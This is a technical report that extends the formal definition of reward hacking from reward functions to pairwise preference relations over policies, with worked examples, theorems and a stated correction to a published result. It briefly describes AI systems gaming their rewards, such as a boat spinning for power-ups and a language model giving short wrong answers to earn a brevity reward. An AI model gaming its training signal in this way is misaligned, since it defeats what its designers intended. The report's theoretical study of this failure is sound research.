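# Defining hackability when the proxy and the target are preference relations over policies

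## Hackability as defined for two reward functions

A reward function assigns a number to what a system does, and reinforcement learning trains the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The function usually stands in for something harder to write down. In a case that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in 2016, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Researchers call such failures reward hacking. The function used in training is the proxy reward, and the one that captures what the designers wanted is the true reward, or target.

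Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of hackability in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable when some change of policy raises the expected total proxy reward and lowers the expected total true reward. This definition requires a number for each policy under both rewards. Some newer methods for aligning language models have no such number for either the proxy or the target. They use pairwise judgments that one response is better than another, and a population's pooled judgments can be cyclic, with *a* preferred to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. "Raises" and "lowers" then need a new meaning. Published work defines hackability for rewards and offers several ways to compare policies by preference, but apparently nobody has yet fully combined the two, so results beyond the published ones need their own proofs. This report covers the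 theory for rewards first because it compares everything else with that theory.

### Return and visit counts

Skalse and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, written p or q, gives a probability for each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return of the trajectory is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the expected return J(p) is the average return over runs of p. A reward function therefore orders all policies from low J to high J.

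There is a second way to compute J(p), and the whole theory rests on it. Let F(p; s, a) be the sum over time steps t of γᵗ times the probability that p is in state s and takes action a at step t. This is the discounted visit count: roughly, how often p takes action a in state s, with late visits counting for less. Each visit at step t adds γᵗR(s, a) to the return, so one can add up the visits first and multiply by the reward afterwards:

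J(p) = Σ R(s, a) · F(p; s, a), summed over all state-action pairs.

Return is therefore linear in visit counts. If one policy's visit counts lie halfway between those of two others, its return lies halfway between theirs under every reward function. Return is generally not linear in action probabilities. For example, an agent in a hallway could mix "always left" and "always right" equally by choosing a direction once and sticking with it, or by choosing afresh at every step. These two methods generally produce different visit counts, so their returns can differ.

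A two-state environment from the same paper is small enough to check by hand. The states are 0 and 1, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 to state 1, an episode is equally likely to start in either state, and γ = 0.5. The policy that always takes action 0 has a visit count of 1.5 for action 0 in state 0 and 0.5 for action 0 in state 1. Every policy's counts add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 2. If action 0 earns 0 in state 0 and 2 in state 1, the policy's expected return is 1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

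The definitions become much simpler for a language model that answers one prompt with one response. The visit count of a response is the probability that the model gives it, and J(p) is the average reward of the responses that p produces.

### The definition, and a cleaning robot

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies p and q with

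J₁(p) < J₁(q) and J₂(p) > J₂(q).

Otherwise they are *unhackable*. Both inequalities are strict, so an unhackable pair can still disagree about ties: one reward may rank one policy above another while the other reward ranks them equally. Two further terms describe the uninteresting cases. A reward is *trivial* on a set of policies if all of them have the same expected return, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they put the policies in the same order. Equivalent rewards are unhackable, and a trivial reward is unhackable with respect to any reward. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

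In the first example, a household robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The owner cares about all rooms equally, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1). One proxy leaves out the kitchen, (1, 1, 0), and another leaves out both the kitchen and the bedroom, (1, 0, 0).

| Rooms cleaned | True (1, 1, 1) | Proxy (1, 1, 0) | Proxy (1, 0, 0) |
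|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable. Any switch that raises it gains at least one point from the attic and bedroom and loses at most one point from the kitchen, so the true reward never falls.

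A reward can be simplified by leaving out a room or by rounding off the rooms' values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth (1, 1.5, 2), the proxy (1, 1, 1) is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one, and all three are worth more than any two. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together are worth 2.5, less than the kitchen alone, but the proxy scores them 2 against 1. The proxy is identical in both cases, so its hackability can't be judged without the true reward. For this robot, Skalse and colleagues offer no simpler test than checking that the two rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

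Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, restate the definition of hackability for prompts and responses and apply it to language models trained on a sum of rewards. When they added a reward for short answers to a reward for correct ones, a small Qwen model answered a question about remainders with a bare eight-token response that was wrong. In this example, the sum of the two rewards is the proxy and correctness is the natural target.

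### Symmetry, sequences and simplification

The definition does not specify which reward is the proxy. Swapping p and q exchanges the two inequalities, so R₁ is hackable with respect to R₂ exactly when R₂ is hackable with respect to R₁. This symmetry is odd, because one reward drives the training and the other measures the damage. Skalse and colleagues consider it the main problem with the strictness of their definition. A complicated behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return makes the pair hackable, even though training on the proxy would hardly ever find it. They note, for example, that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple behaviours of this kind are more worrying because they can appear early in training and lead the designers to trust the proxy before further training moves the agent away from them.

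Skalse and colleagues point out that adding the direction of training to the definition does not change which pairs of reward functions are hackable. Call a sequence of policies an improvement path if each has a strictly higher proxy return than the one before. The alternative definition calls a pair hackable if some improvement path ends at a lower true return than it started with. If the two reward functions rank policies p and q in opposite ways, then stepping from the one with the lower proxy return to the other is such a path. Conversely, if a longer path ends at a lower true return than it started with, its last policy has a higher proxy return than its first, so those two policies satisfy the original definition. This converse requires "greater than" to be transitive, which is always true for numbers but can fail for cyclic preferences, where the two definitions can differ.

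The notion of a *simplification* breaks the symmetry. R₂ simplifies R₁ if it never reverses a strict ranking of R₁, keeps every tie of R₁, and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. The rounded proxy (1, 1, 1) simplifies (1, 1.5, 2). The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable with respect to the true reward (1, 1, 1) but does not simplify it, because the proxy separates the attic from the kitchen and the true reward ties them.

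### Any policy set with volume

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or left it. If it can also choose at random, the proxy (1, 1, 0) is no longer safe. Cleaning only the kitchen gives a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Cleaning only the attic with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing, gives 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

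The coin matters beyond this example. A set of policies contains an open set if, for at least one policy in it, every small enough change to that policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues states that *if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it.* The theorem assumes nothing about how the environment moves from state to state. In outline, the proof goes as follows.

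1. *From policies to visit counts.* Every policy in an open set gives each action a positive probability, and so reaches every state. Its action probabilities can then be read off its visit counts: the probability of a in s is F(p; s, a) divided by the total count for s. Different policies therefore have different visit counts. The map from policies to counts is continuous and both sides have the same dimension, so a theorem of topology (invariance of domain) guarantees that the resulting visit counts form an open set too. Around some vector f of visit counts there is a small ball, and some policy in the set realises each point of it.

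2. *Inside the ball.* Both returns are linear there, so each has a single direction of steepest increase, the same at every point. Scale these directions to length 1 and call them g₁ and g₂; they exist because neither reward is trivial. Suppose they differ, and take a short step from f along v = g₁ − g₂. The first return rises, because g₁·v = 1 − g₁·g₂ is positive. The second falls, because g₂·v = g₁·g₂ − 1 is negative. Some policy realises the point where the step ends, so the pair is hackable.

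3. *Outside the ball.* If the pair is unhackable, then, g₁ and g₂ must coincide. By linearity J₂ equals a positive multiple of J₁ plus a constant, for every policy and not only for those in the ball. The two rewards put all policies in the same order.

The published proof uses hyperplanes of equal return for the second step, and the explicit direction v is a shorter way to reach the same conclusion. The result depends on linearity, because two functions that are not both linear can be unhackable without being equivalent. For example, x and max(x, 0) never move in opposite directions, but max(x, 0) is flat for negative x and sloped for positive x, which is impossible for a linear function.

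The second corollary shows that Theorem 1 still applies when we consider only good policies, the ones a competent training method would end up at. Take all policies whose return is within ε of the best, for any ε above 0. Start from an optimal policy and mix in a little randomness, so that every action has positive probability. Return varies continuously with the action probabilities, so with little enough randomness this policy and all its close neighbours are within ε of the best. The set therefore contains an open set, and Theorem 1 applies. The theorem also applies to nearly deterministic policies, which in each state give some action a probability of at least δ, for some fixed δ below 1.

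*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers Theorem 1 with a different proof. The paper studies planning with an inaccurate model of the environment, where visit counts differ between the model and reality and the linear argument fails. Its proof uses the gradients of the two returns in policy space. If some direction raises one return and lowers the other, there is a reversal. Otherwise, the gradients point the same way everywhere, which implies that the orderings agree. The search for a direction in the second step therefore works without linearity in visit counts, but the third step needs a longer argument.

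### Finite policy sets, and a correction

For finite sets of policies, however, Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues guarantees non-trivial unhackable rewards. If the set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for any reward R₁ there is a non-trivial reward R₂ such that the two are unhackable but not equivalent. The set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment is one example. The idea of the proof is to turn R₁ gradually into its negative, −R₁. Along the way, a strict ranking has to flip, and just before it flips it becomes a tie. At the first tie, no ranking has yet reversed, so the reward at that point is unhackable with respect to R₁, and the tie makes it non-equivalent.

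The two-state environment shows that the guarantee for such a proxy can fail when a policy is even slightly random. Here 01 denotes the policy that takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and the other deterministic policies are named the same way. Suppose the true reward for actions 0 and 1 is 0 and 3 in state 0, and 2 and 1.2 in state 1. The returns of 00, 01, 11 and 10 are then 1, 1.2, 3.3 and 5. The proxy changes only the 1.2, lowering it to 1, which gives a reward that Skalse and colleagues use as an example of a simplification. The returns become 1, 1, 3 and 5, so the first two policies tie and no pair reverses order. Now consider a policy that matches 00 except that it chooses action 1 in state 0 two percent of the time. Its return is about 1.12 under both rewards, so switching to it from 01 raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.12 and lowers the true return from 1.2 to 1.12.

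As worded, Theorem 2 is also false in a corner case. Suppose the set has exactly two policies, and R₁ ranks p above q. A non-trivial R₂ must also rank one above the other. If it ranks p higher, it is equivalent to R₁, and if it ranks q higher, the pair is hackable. Any non-trivial unhackable proxy must therefore be equivalent to the target. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the theorem fails somewhat more generally, whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line. Every difference in return is then a multiple of the same number, so a reward function can only keep the whole order, reverse it, or make all the policies equal. This is always the case for a language model with only two possible responses to a prompt, however many mixtures of the two one considers.

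The error is in the step that constructs a path from R₁ to −R₁ that avoids trivial rewards. When the visit counts lie on a line, the trivial rewards form a hyperplane with R₁ on one side and −R₁ on the other, so every path crosses it. The corrected theorem requires visit counts that are not collinear, and the original proof works under that condition. Both the preprint and the version that Skalse and colleagues published in the NeurIPS 2022 proceedings have the uncorrected wording. Theorem 1 is unaffected, but the same problem occurs in a corollary stating that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever there are at least two policies and all have different returns. The corollary fails for two policies because the only possible tie makes the reward trivial.

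### From rewards to orderings

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". A single reversal anywhere in the policy set makes a pair hackable, however small the reversal is and however unlikely training is to encounter it. They suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or counting how many policies are out of order. Other researchers have since proposed weaker definitions, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents one of them alongside the original. The results of Skalse and colleagues also cover only finite environments with rewards that depend on the current state and action. They add that a hackable pair is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise points out that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to determine whether the policy produced by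 training does well or badly.

Skalse and colleagues remark in passing, before their proofs, that their definitions "only depend on the policy orderings" that the two rewards induce. The definitions of hackable, trivial, equivalent and simplification use only the comparisons J(p) < J(q), not the size of J. Any pairwise comparison of policies can therefore replace expected return in these definitions, including a preference relation with no reward behind it. The theorems do not automatically carry over, because their proofs use linearity as well as order.

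What the preference-based methods have to work with is a *pairwise preference function*. For two outcomes y and y', such as two responses to the same prompt, P(y over y') is the probability that y is preferred to y'. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, read it as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers y, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define it the same way for a population of annotators. The two directions add up to 1:

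P(y over y') + P(y' over y) = 1.

An outcome compared with itself therefore gets 1/2. The standard approach to training on human feedback also assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that P(y over y') is an increasing function of r(y) − r(y'). A general preference function need not satisfy this assumption.

It is convenient to shift the scale so that an even contest sits at zero. The *margin* of y over y' is

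M(y, y') = P(y over y') − 1/2.

If 70 of 100 annotators prefer y to y', the margin of y over y' is 0.2 and the margin of y' over y is −0.2. Swapping the outcomes always flips the sign, a property called skew-symmetry. The margins in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) run from −1 to 1, while M runs from −1/2 to 1/2. The sign, which determines which outcome wins, is the same on both scales. But M compares outcomes, whereas hackability relates two ways of ranking policies, and a policy may produce many outcomes with different probabilities.

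## Comparing policies by their head-to-head win rate

The most direct way to get from outcomes to policies is to hold a contest. Give both policies the same prompt, draw one response y from p and, independently, one response y' from q, and take the margin of y over y'. The average over all such draws is

φ(p, q) = Σ p(y) q(y') M(y, y'), summed over all pairs of responses.

The number φ(p, q) is the probability that p's response beats q's, counting a tie between responses as half a win, minus 1/2. Policy p beats q when φ(p, q) is positive, which defines the *head-to-head relation* among policies. Munos and colleagues compare policies the same way, except that they also count an even contest as a win. Hackability requires strict comparisons, so an even contest is a tie here.

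Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer response x to response z. Policy p gives x with probability 0.8 and otherwise z, and policy q gives each with probability 0.5. In 40 percent of contests p gives x and q gives z, and in 10 percent the reverse happens. In the rest they give the same response, which counts as half a win for each. The average margin over one half is 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.06, so p's win rate is 56 percent.

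Like the margin, φ is skew-symmetric, meaning φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), so every policy ties with itself. It is also bilinear, or linear in each policy separately. For example, if a policy is an equal mixture of two others, its margin against any fixed opponent is the average of theirs.

### When the contest reduces to expected return

Suppose the margin is additive, M(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') for some reward r. The probabilities of each policy sum to 1, so the double sum splits into two single ones:

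φ(p, q) = Σ p(y) r(y) − Σ q(y') r(y') = J(p) − J(q).

In this case p beats q exactly when p has the higher expected return, and the theory for rewards is a special case of the theory for margins. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, point out that a margin is additive only if M(a, c) = M(a, b) + M(b, c) for all outcomes a, b and c. The condition is also sufficient, because for any fixed outcome b, setting r(y) = M(y, b) gives M(y, y') = M(y, b) + M(b, y') = r(y) − r(y').

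Additivity is a much stronger condition than the absence of cycles. If 90 percent of people prefer *a* to *b* and 90 percent prefer *b* to *c*, an additive margin would require 130 percent to prefer *a* to *c*.

The usual model of human comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, fails the condition too. It gives each response a score r and sets the odds that y beats y' to e^(r(y) − r(y')). Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose scores are 0, log 2 and log 9. One policy always gives the middle-scoring response, for a mean score of about 0.69. Another gives the lowest-scoring response with probability 2/3 and the highest-scoring with probability 1/3, for a mean of about 0.73. The first policy has the lower mean but beats the second with probability 50/99. Always giving the highest-scoring response is best by both measures, so the conflict affects the choice of policy only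 when that policy is ruled out, for example by a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the conflict by using the log-odds as the margin instead of the probability. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds are exactly r(y) − r(y'), so the head-to-head comparison ranks policies by expected return. The same annotators' answers therefore support two margins that give the same ranking for every pair of responses but different rankings for some pairs of policies. However, a unanimous preference has infinite log-odds, and preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model may not be additive on the log-odds scale.

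### Nine ranked responses

Munos and colleagues adapt an old dice puzzle to show how far win rates can depart from a ranking. Nine responses are ranked 1 to 9, and the higher number always wins. Policy A picks uniformly from {2, 4, 9}, B from {1, 6, 8} and C from {3, 5, 7}. Each contest between two policies has nine equally likely pairings of responses.

| Contest | Pairings that the first policy wins | Wins out of 9 |
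|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 and 4 beat 1; 9 beats 1, 6 and 8 | 5 |
| B against C | 6 beats 3 and 5; 8 beats 3, 5 and 7 | 5 |
| C against A | 3 beats 2; 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4 | 5 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, which is 1/18 above one half. The single judge's ranking is complete and free of noise, so the cycle comes entirely from the randomness of the policies.

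Munos and colleagues also use the same nine numbers to build a more familiar kind of cycle, which comes from disagreement between people. Three people score three responses. They give the first response 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7. Each person has a consistent ranking, but two out of three prefer the first response to the second, two out of three the second to the third, and two out of three the third to the first. The responses themselves therefore form a cycle. In the dice example only the policies do, so a preference function can be transitive over responses without being transitive over policies.

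If the reward of each response on the dice is its rank, all three policies have an expected return of 5. Raising the reward of response 9 to 12 doesn't change the ranking, so the win rates stay the same and C still beats A. But A's expected return rises to 6, while C's remains 5. In the nine pairings, A wins four times by a total of 22 points and loses five times by a total of 13. A has the higher expected return despite losing more often because expected return depends on the size of each win as well as the number of wins.

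Any reward that does not give A, B and C the same expected return forms a hackable pair with the head-to-head relation. The differences around the cycle, J(A) − J(B), J(B) − J(C) and J(C) − J(A), add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is negative. For that pair, the policy that wins head-to-head has the lower expected return.

Under both measures, the preferences follow exactly from the reward, yet a proxy that used one measure and a target that used the other would meet the definition of hackability. A reversal between win rate and expected return is therefore not in itself evidence that the proxy omits something the designers care about. Isolating such an omission requires using the same kind of comparison for the proxy and the target.

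In the dice example, always giving response 9 is the best policy by both measures. When the reward of an action is random, the two measures can have different best policies. In an example from *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), one action always earns 0, and another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky action wins nine comparisons out of ten, although its mean reward is −1.1. Training on the win rate would favour it, because a loss of 20 counts for no more than a loss of 1. The same paper proves that when rewards are deterministic, gradient training on the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy is stable only at policies that always choose a best action, so this cannot happen.

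This is the strongest reason not to treat the win rate as a neutral substitute for expected return. The win rate ignores the size of losses, which is the most important information when those sizes are meaningful and some losses are catastrophic. But if annotators have only reported which of two responses they prefer, there may be no size information to lose.

### Fishburn's bilinear utility

Decision theorists have also studied functions like φ. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, a person prefers lottery p to lottery q when u(p) > u(q), where u is linear in the probabilities. A policy that answers one prompt is such a lottery, with responses as prizes. Peter Fishburn's *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982) replaces the difference u(p) − u(q) with a single function φ(p, q) and requires only that φ be skew-symmetric and bilinear. This theory is called skew-symmetric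 bilinear (SSB) utility.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that a preference relation over lotteries has such a φ exactly when it satisfies three conditions:

- *Continuity.* A strict preference survives any small enough change to either lottery.
- *Convexity.* If two lotteries both beat p, so does every mixture of them. The same holds for two lotteries that lose to p, and for two that do not lose to it or do not beat it.
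- *Symmetry.* Among the mixtures of any three lotteries, the lines of indifference are either parallel or all pass through one point, which may lie outside the triangle that the three lotteries form.

Symmetry is the least intuitive of these. Fishburn justified it by arguing that the strength of a preference for p over q should equal, with the sign reversed, the strength of the preference for q over p. He was "a bit uncertain" whether this was a testable hypothesis or closer to a convention. For win rates it holds by construction, because the probability that p beats q and the probability that q beats p add up to 1.

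The function φ is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. A utility function u also allows the addition of a constant, but φ does not, since every lottery must tie with itself. So if two margins produce the same head-to-head relation over all mixtures of responses, one is a positive multiple of the other. Changing the relative sizes of the margins for individual pairs of responses therefore reorders some pair of policies, or creates or breaks a tie between them, even if the winner of each pair of responses stays the same. This is why the probability margin and the log-odds margin disagreed in the Bradley–Terry case, where neither is a multiple of the other.

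If preferences are also transitive and satisfy independence, φ reduces to a difference in ordinary utility, φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). Independence requires that mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them is better.

The dice violate independence as well as transitivity. C beats A, but when each is mixed half and half with B, the mixture containing C loses to the mixture containing A. By bilinearity, the margin between the mixtures is the average of four margins: 1/18 for C against A, −1/18 for C against B, −1/18 for B against A, and 0 for B against itself. The average is −1/72. With expected return, a component that both policies share cancels out. In a contest it may not, because B also meets the other half of the opposing mixture, and B beats C but loses to A.

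Fishburn's lotteries involve one set of prizes, whereas a language model faces many prompts. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, extend the comparison to acts whose results depend on an uncertain state of the world. They compute φ between the two acts' results in each state, then average over the states. Munos and colleagues use the same comparison with prompts in place of states. They have both policies answer the same prompt and average the margin over prompts.

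Language-model training also uses this theory directly. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a preference model that represents each response as a vector of length 1 and scores a pair of responses with a fixed skew-symmetric matrix. In the simplest version, the vectors lie in a plane, and the score is proportional to the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin, which no single score per response could represent.

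### Why a population's preferences might take this form

Brandl and Brandt's main result is an argument for the win rate. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three alternatives, no method of combining people's rankings into one transitive ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Brandl and Brandt drop the transitivity requirement and allow lotteries over the alternatives. They keep three of the conditions: the combined preference must respect unanimous preferences (Pareto optimality), the comparison of lotteries over a set of alternatives must not depend on what people think of alternatives outside that set, and all people must count equally.

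With at least five alternatives and a varied enough range of possible preferences, only one method remains. It compares policies p and q by drawing one alternative from each and a person at random. The population prefers p if that person is more likely to prefer the alternative from p than the one from q. This comparison uses the head-to-head win rate, with P taken over the whole population.

The conditions also require each person to compare lotteries by which is more likely to produce the alternative he or she ranks higher. As Brandl and Brandt acknowledge, this excludes the intensity of individual preferences, so a person cannot express that one alternative is far better than another. The theorem is a good reason to use the win rate as the target when only rankings are available, but it gives no reason to prefer the win rate to a reward whose sizes are known, as in the example with the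 loss of 20.

Individual preferences of this kind can produce cycles among lotteries over four ranked alternatives, but not over three, an effect known as the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. Call the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, from best to worst. The first lottery always gives *c*. The second gives *a* with probability 2/5 and *d* with probability 3/5. The third gives *b* with probability 3/5 and *d* with probability 2/5. The first lottery beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The conditions for a cycle are easy to meet among randomised language models because they choose from an enormous number of responses.

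### An unbeaten policy despite the cycles

If A, B and C are the only policies available, none is best, since each loses to another. Once mixtures are also available, an unbeaten policy always exists. Brandl and Brandt trace the general result to Hugo Sonnenschein, who showed in 1971 that continuity and convexity guarantee a maximal element without assuming transitivity. The set of options must be closed and bounded and contain every mixture of its members.

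The proof for φ uses a game in which one player chooses p, another chooses q, and the first receives φ(p, q) from the second. Let v be the most that the first player can guarantee. By the minimax theorem, the second player can hold the first to v, and so can guarantee −v. Because φ is skew-symmetric, the two players are in the same position and can guarantee the same amount, so v = −v, which gives v = 0. Some policy m therefore satisfies φ(m, q) ≥ 0 for every q.

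Munos and colleagues call m a Nash equilibrium, and social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery. *REBEL* (2024) calls it a minimax winner and traces the idea to work on voting from the 1960s onwards and to research on learning from pairwise duels.

Brandl and Brandt give an example in which 100 delegates must choose among four budget proposals, A, B, C and D. Seventy prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A, so these three proposals form a cycle. Ninety delegates prefer A to D and 90 prefer C to D, while 55 prefer D to B. The only unbeaten mixture gives A and B a weight of 1/6 each and C a weight of 2/3. It ties with A, B and C and beats D. Against A, for instance, B loses by 40 votes and C wins by 10, and the weighted margins cancel because 1/6 × 40 = 2/3 × 10.

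Calling a policy unbeaten claims less than calling it best by expected return. The equal mixture of the three dice policies ties with A, B, C and every mixture of them, so it beats none of them. The choice is still stable in that m remains unbeaten if an option it does not use is removed. More generally, Brandl and Brandt show that choosing the unbeaten elements of a continuous, convex relation is equivalent to satisfying two standard tests of consistent choice. A chosen option must still be chosen from any smaller set that contains it, and an option chosen from each of two sets must be chosen from their combination.

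A familiar objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. Someone who prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* will pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with the original item and less money. Brandl and Brandt reply that the trick depends on offering the options two at a time. A person who could choose from all mixtures at once would pick the unbeaten one and have no reason to trade it away. This reply works for an agent that can choose from the whole set, but it is less reassuring about a training process that only ever compares the current policy with a slightly different one, because that process is also offered one exchange at a time.

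### Sequential problems

A policy that acts over many steps needs a decision about what the contest compares. In a *Markov decision contest*, the model that Colaço Carr and colleagues introduce, the outcomes are state-action pairs, and the margin M compares one such pair with another. The policy's occupancy measure x(p; s, a) is the fraction of time that p spends taking action a in state s in the long run. The average margin is then

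φ(p, q) = Σ x(p; s, a) · x(q; s', a') · M((s, a), (s', a')), summed over both pairs.

The contest between p and q is scored by the average of M when a random moment from a long run of p is compared with an independent random moment from a long run of q. A policy solves the contest if its average against every other policy is at least zero. When M is a difference of rewards, the contest reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process in which the goal is the highest average reward per step.

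The discounted visit counts F of Skalse and colleagues can replace x. They sum to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1, so with an additive margin the formula gives (J(p) − J(q))/(1 − γ). The extra factor is positive, so it doesn't change which policy wins. Like expected return, φ is linear in each policy's visit counts.

Most earlier work on preferences in sequential problems compares whole trajectories rather than single steps, and this choice can change which policy wins. Suppose each trajectory lasts three steps. One policy produces steps of quality 5, 5 and 0, and another produces 4, 4 and 4. A judge who sees a random step from each policy and picks the higher quality favours the uneven policy two times out of three, while a judge who compares total quality over whole trajectories always favours the steady one. So a claim that one policy beats another needs to specify which outcomes are being compared.

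Comparing state-action pairs keeps the problem manageable. Colaço Carr and colleagues assume that, under every deterministic policy, the process eventually settles into a single group of recurring states, wherever it starts. The achievable occupancy measures then form a closed convex set described by linear equations, so the minimax argument applies. It follows that some policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state is unbeaten, even by policies that remember the whole history. This policy may need to randomize, whereas an ordinary decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

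Finding the solution is also about as easy as it is for rewards, which Colaço Carr and colleagues find surprising because the model is much more general. The standard way to solve the game treats each deterministic policy as a separate move. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 such policies, and the number doubles with each added state. Their linear program needs 31 variables and 51 constraints for the same problem because it works directly with occupancy measures.

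They also tested a learning algorithm for larger problems. In one task, a simulated two-legged walker had cyclic goals, with moments when it was mainly high preferred to moments when it was mainly fast, fast preferred to stable, and stable preferred to high. An unbeaten policy must spend a third of its time in each condition. The researchers trained separate opponents to exploit the learned policies and used the opponents' advantage to estimate how far those policies were from unbeaten. As training went on, this estimated advantage shrank and the walker divided its time more evenly. A cyclic preference can therefore work as a training objective, at least when the algorithm aims for an unbeaten policy.

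### Frameworks that start from an ordering

Another way to do without rewards is to start with a ranking of policies, whatever its source. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective, from ordinary rewards and temporal logic to a direct list of which policy is at least as good as which. They define an objective as a total preorder, which is a transitive ranking that compares every two policies and allows ties. They study whole rankings, and not only the optimal policy, because training often falls short of the optimum, which is also a motivation for the definition of hackability. But the head-to-head relation of the dice is not transitive, so it is not an objective under their definition, and even the most permissive of the 17 formalisms cannot express it.

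In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) let the goal of a *Direct Preference Process* be any binary relation over probability distributions of trajectories. Their theorems assume transitivity, but they show that transitivity alone does not guarantee an optimal policy. In their counterexample, taking one action is good if the process is certain to begin in a particular way, and bad otherwise. No policy can make that beginning certain at the outset, so the best plan is never to take the action. If the process then begins that way, taking the action becomes best. The ranking is a total preorder, but no policy is optimal at every point in the process.

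A weak form of independence, which they call consistency, rules out such cases. It requires that if one distribution is at least as good as another, mixing both with the same third distribution does not reverse that ranking. A total preorder with this property always has a deterministic optimal policy, even if no reward function represents it. For example, a goal might rank policies by one score and use a second score only to break ties. This goal has optimal policies, but no single expected reward reproduces its ranking, because no gain in the second score can make up for even a tiny loss in the first.

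The theorem does not cover the dice, which are neither transitive nor consistent, as the mixture with B showed. Fishburn's SSB utility relaxes expected utility by dropping transitivity and independence while keeping continuity, whereas the existence theorem for the Direct Preference Process drops continuity and keeps transitivity and some independence.

A total preorder is attractive for defining hackability because a sequence of improvements can never return to the policy it started from. But Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues, which leaves no interesting unhackable pairs, does not hold for all total preorders. Subramani and colleagues consider an objective that values reaching a probability of 0.5 of some event and is indifferent to anything beyond that. Let this objective be the proxy and the probability itself be the target. Whenever the proxy strictly prefers one policy, that policy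 has the higher probability, so the pair is unhackable. The proxy is not trivial, and it is not equivalent to the target because it ties probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Its ranking is transitive but not linear, whereas the head-to-head relation can be cyclic even though φ is linear in each policy.

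## The definition and its main theorem restated for preferences

Let M₁ be the margin used in training and M₂ the margin that captures what the designers want, and let φ₁ and φ₂ be the head-to-head comparisons they produce. The proxy and the target are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies p and q with

φ₁(p, q) > 0 and φ₂(p, q) < 0.

In words, p beats q under the proxy but loses to q under the target. This definition, derived here, replaces the difference in expected return in Skalse and colleagues' definition with φ. It reduces to the original when both margins are additive. It also covers mixed cases, such as a scalar reward trained against a population's preferences.

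The definition works even when preferences are cyclic, because it applies to two policies at a time and φ gives each pair a single number, regardless of the other policies in the set. No preference is hackable against itself, because φ(p, q) cannot be both positive and negative. If hackability were defined by improvement paths, a cyclic preference could count as hackable against itself, which is a good reason to use pairs instead. Like the original, the definition is symmetric between proxy and target.

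The other terms carry over in the same way.

| Term | For rewards | For pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | J(p) = J(q) for all p and q in the set | φ(p, q) = 0 for all p and q in the set |
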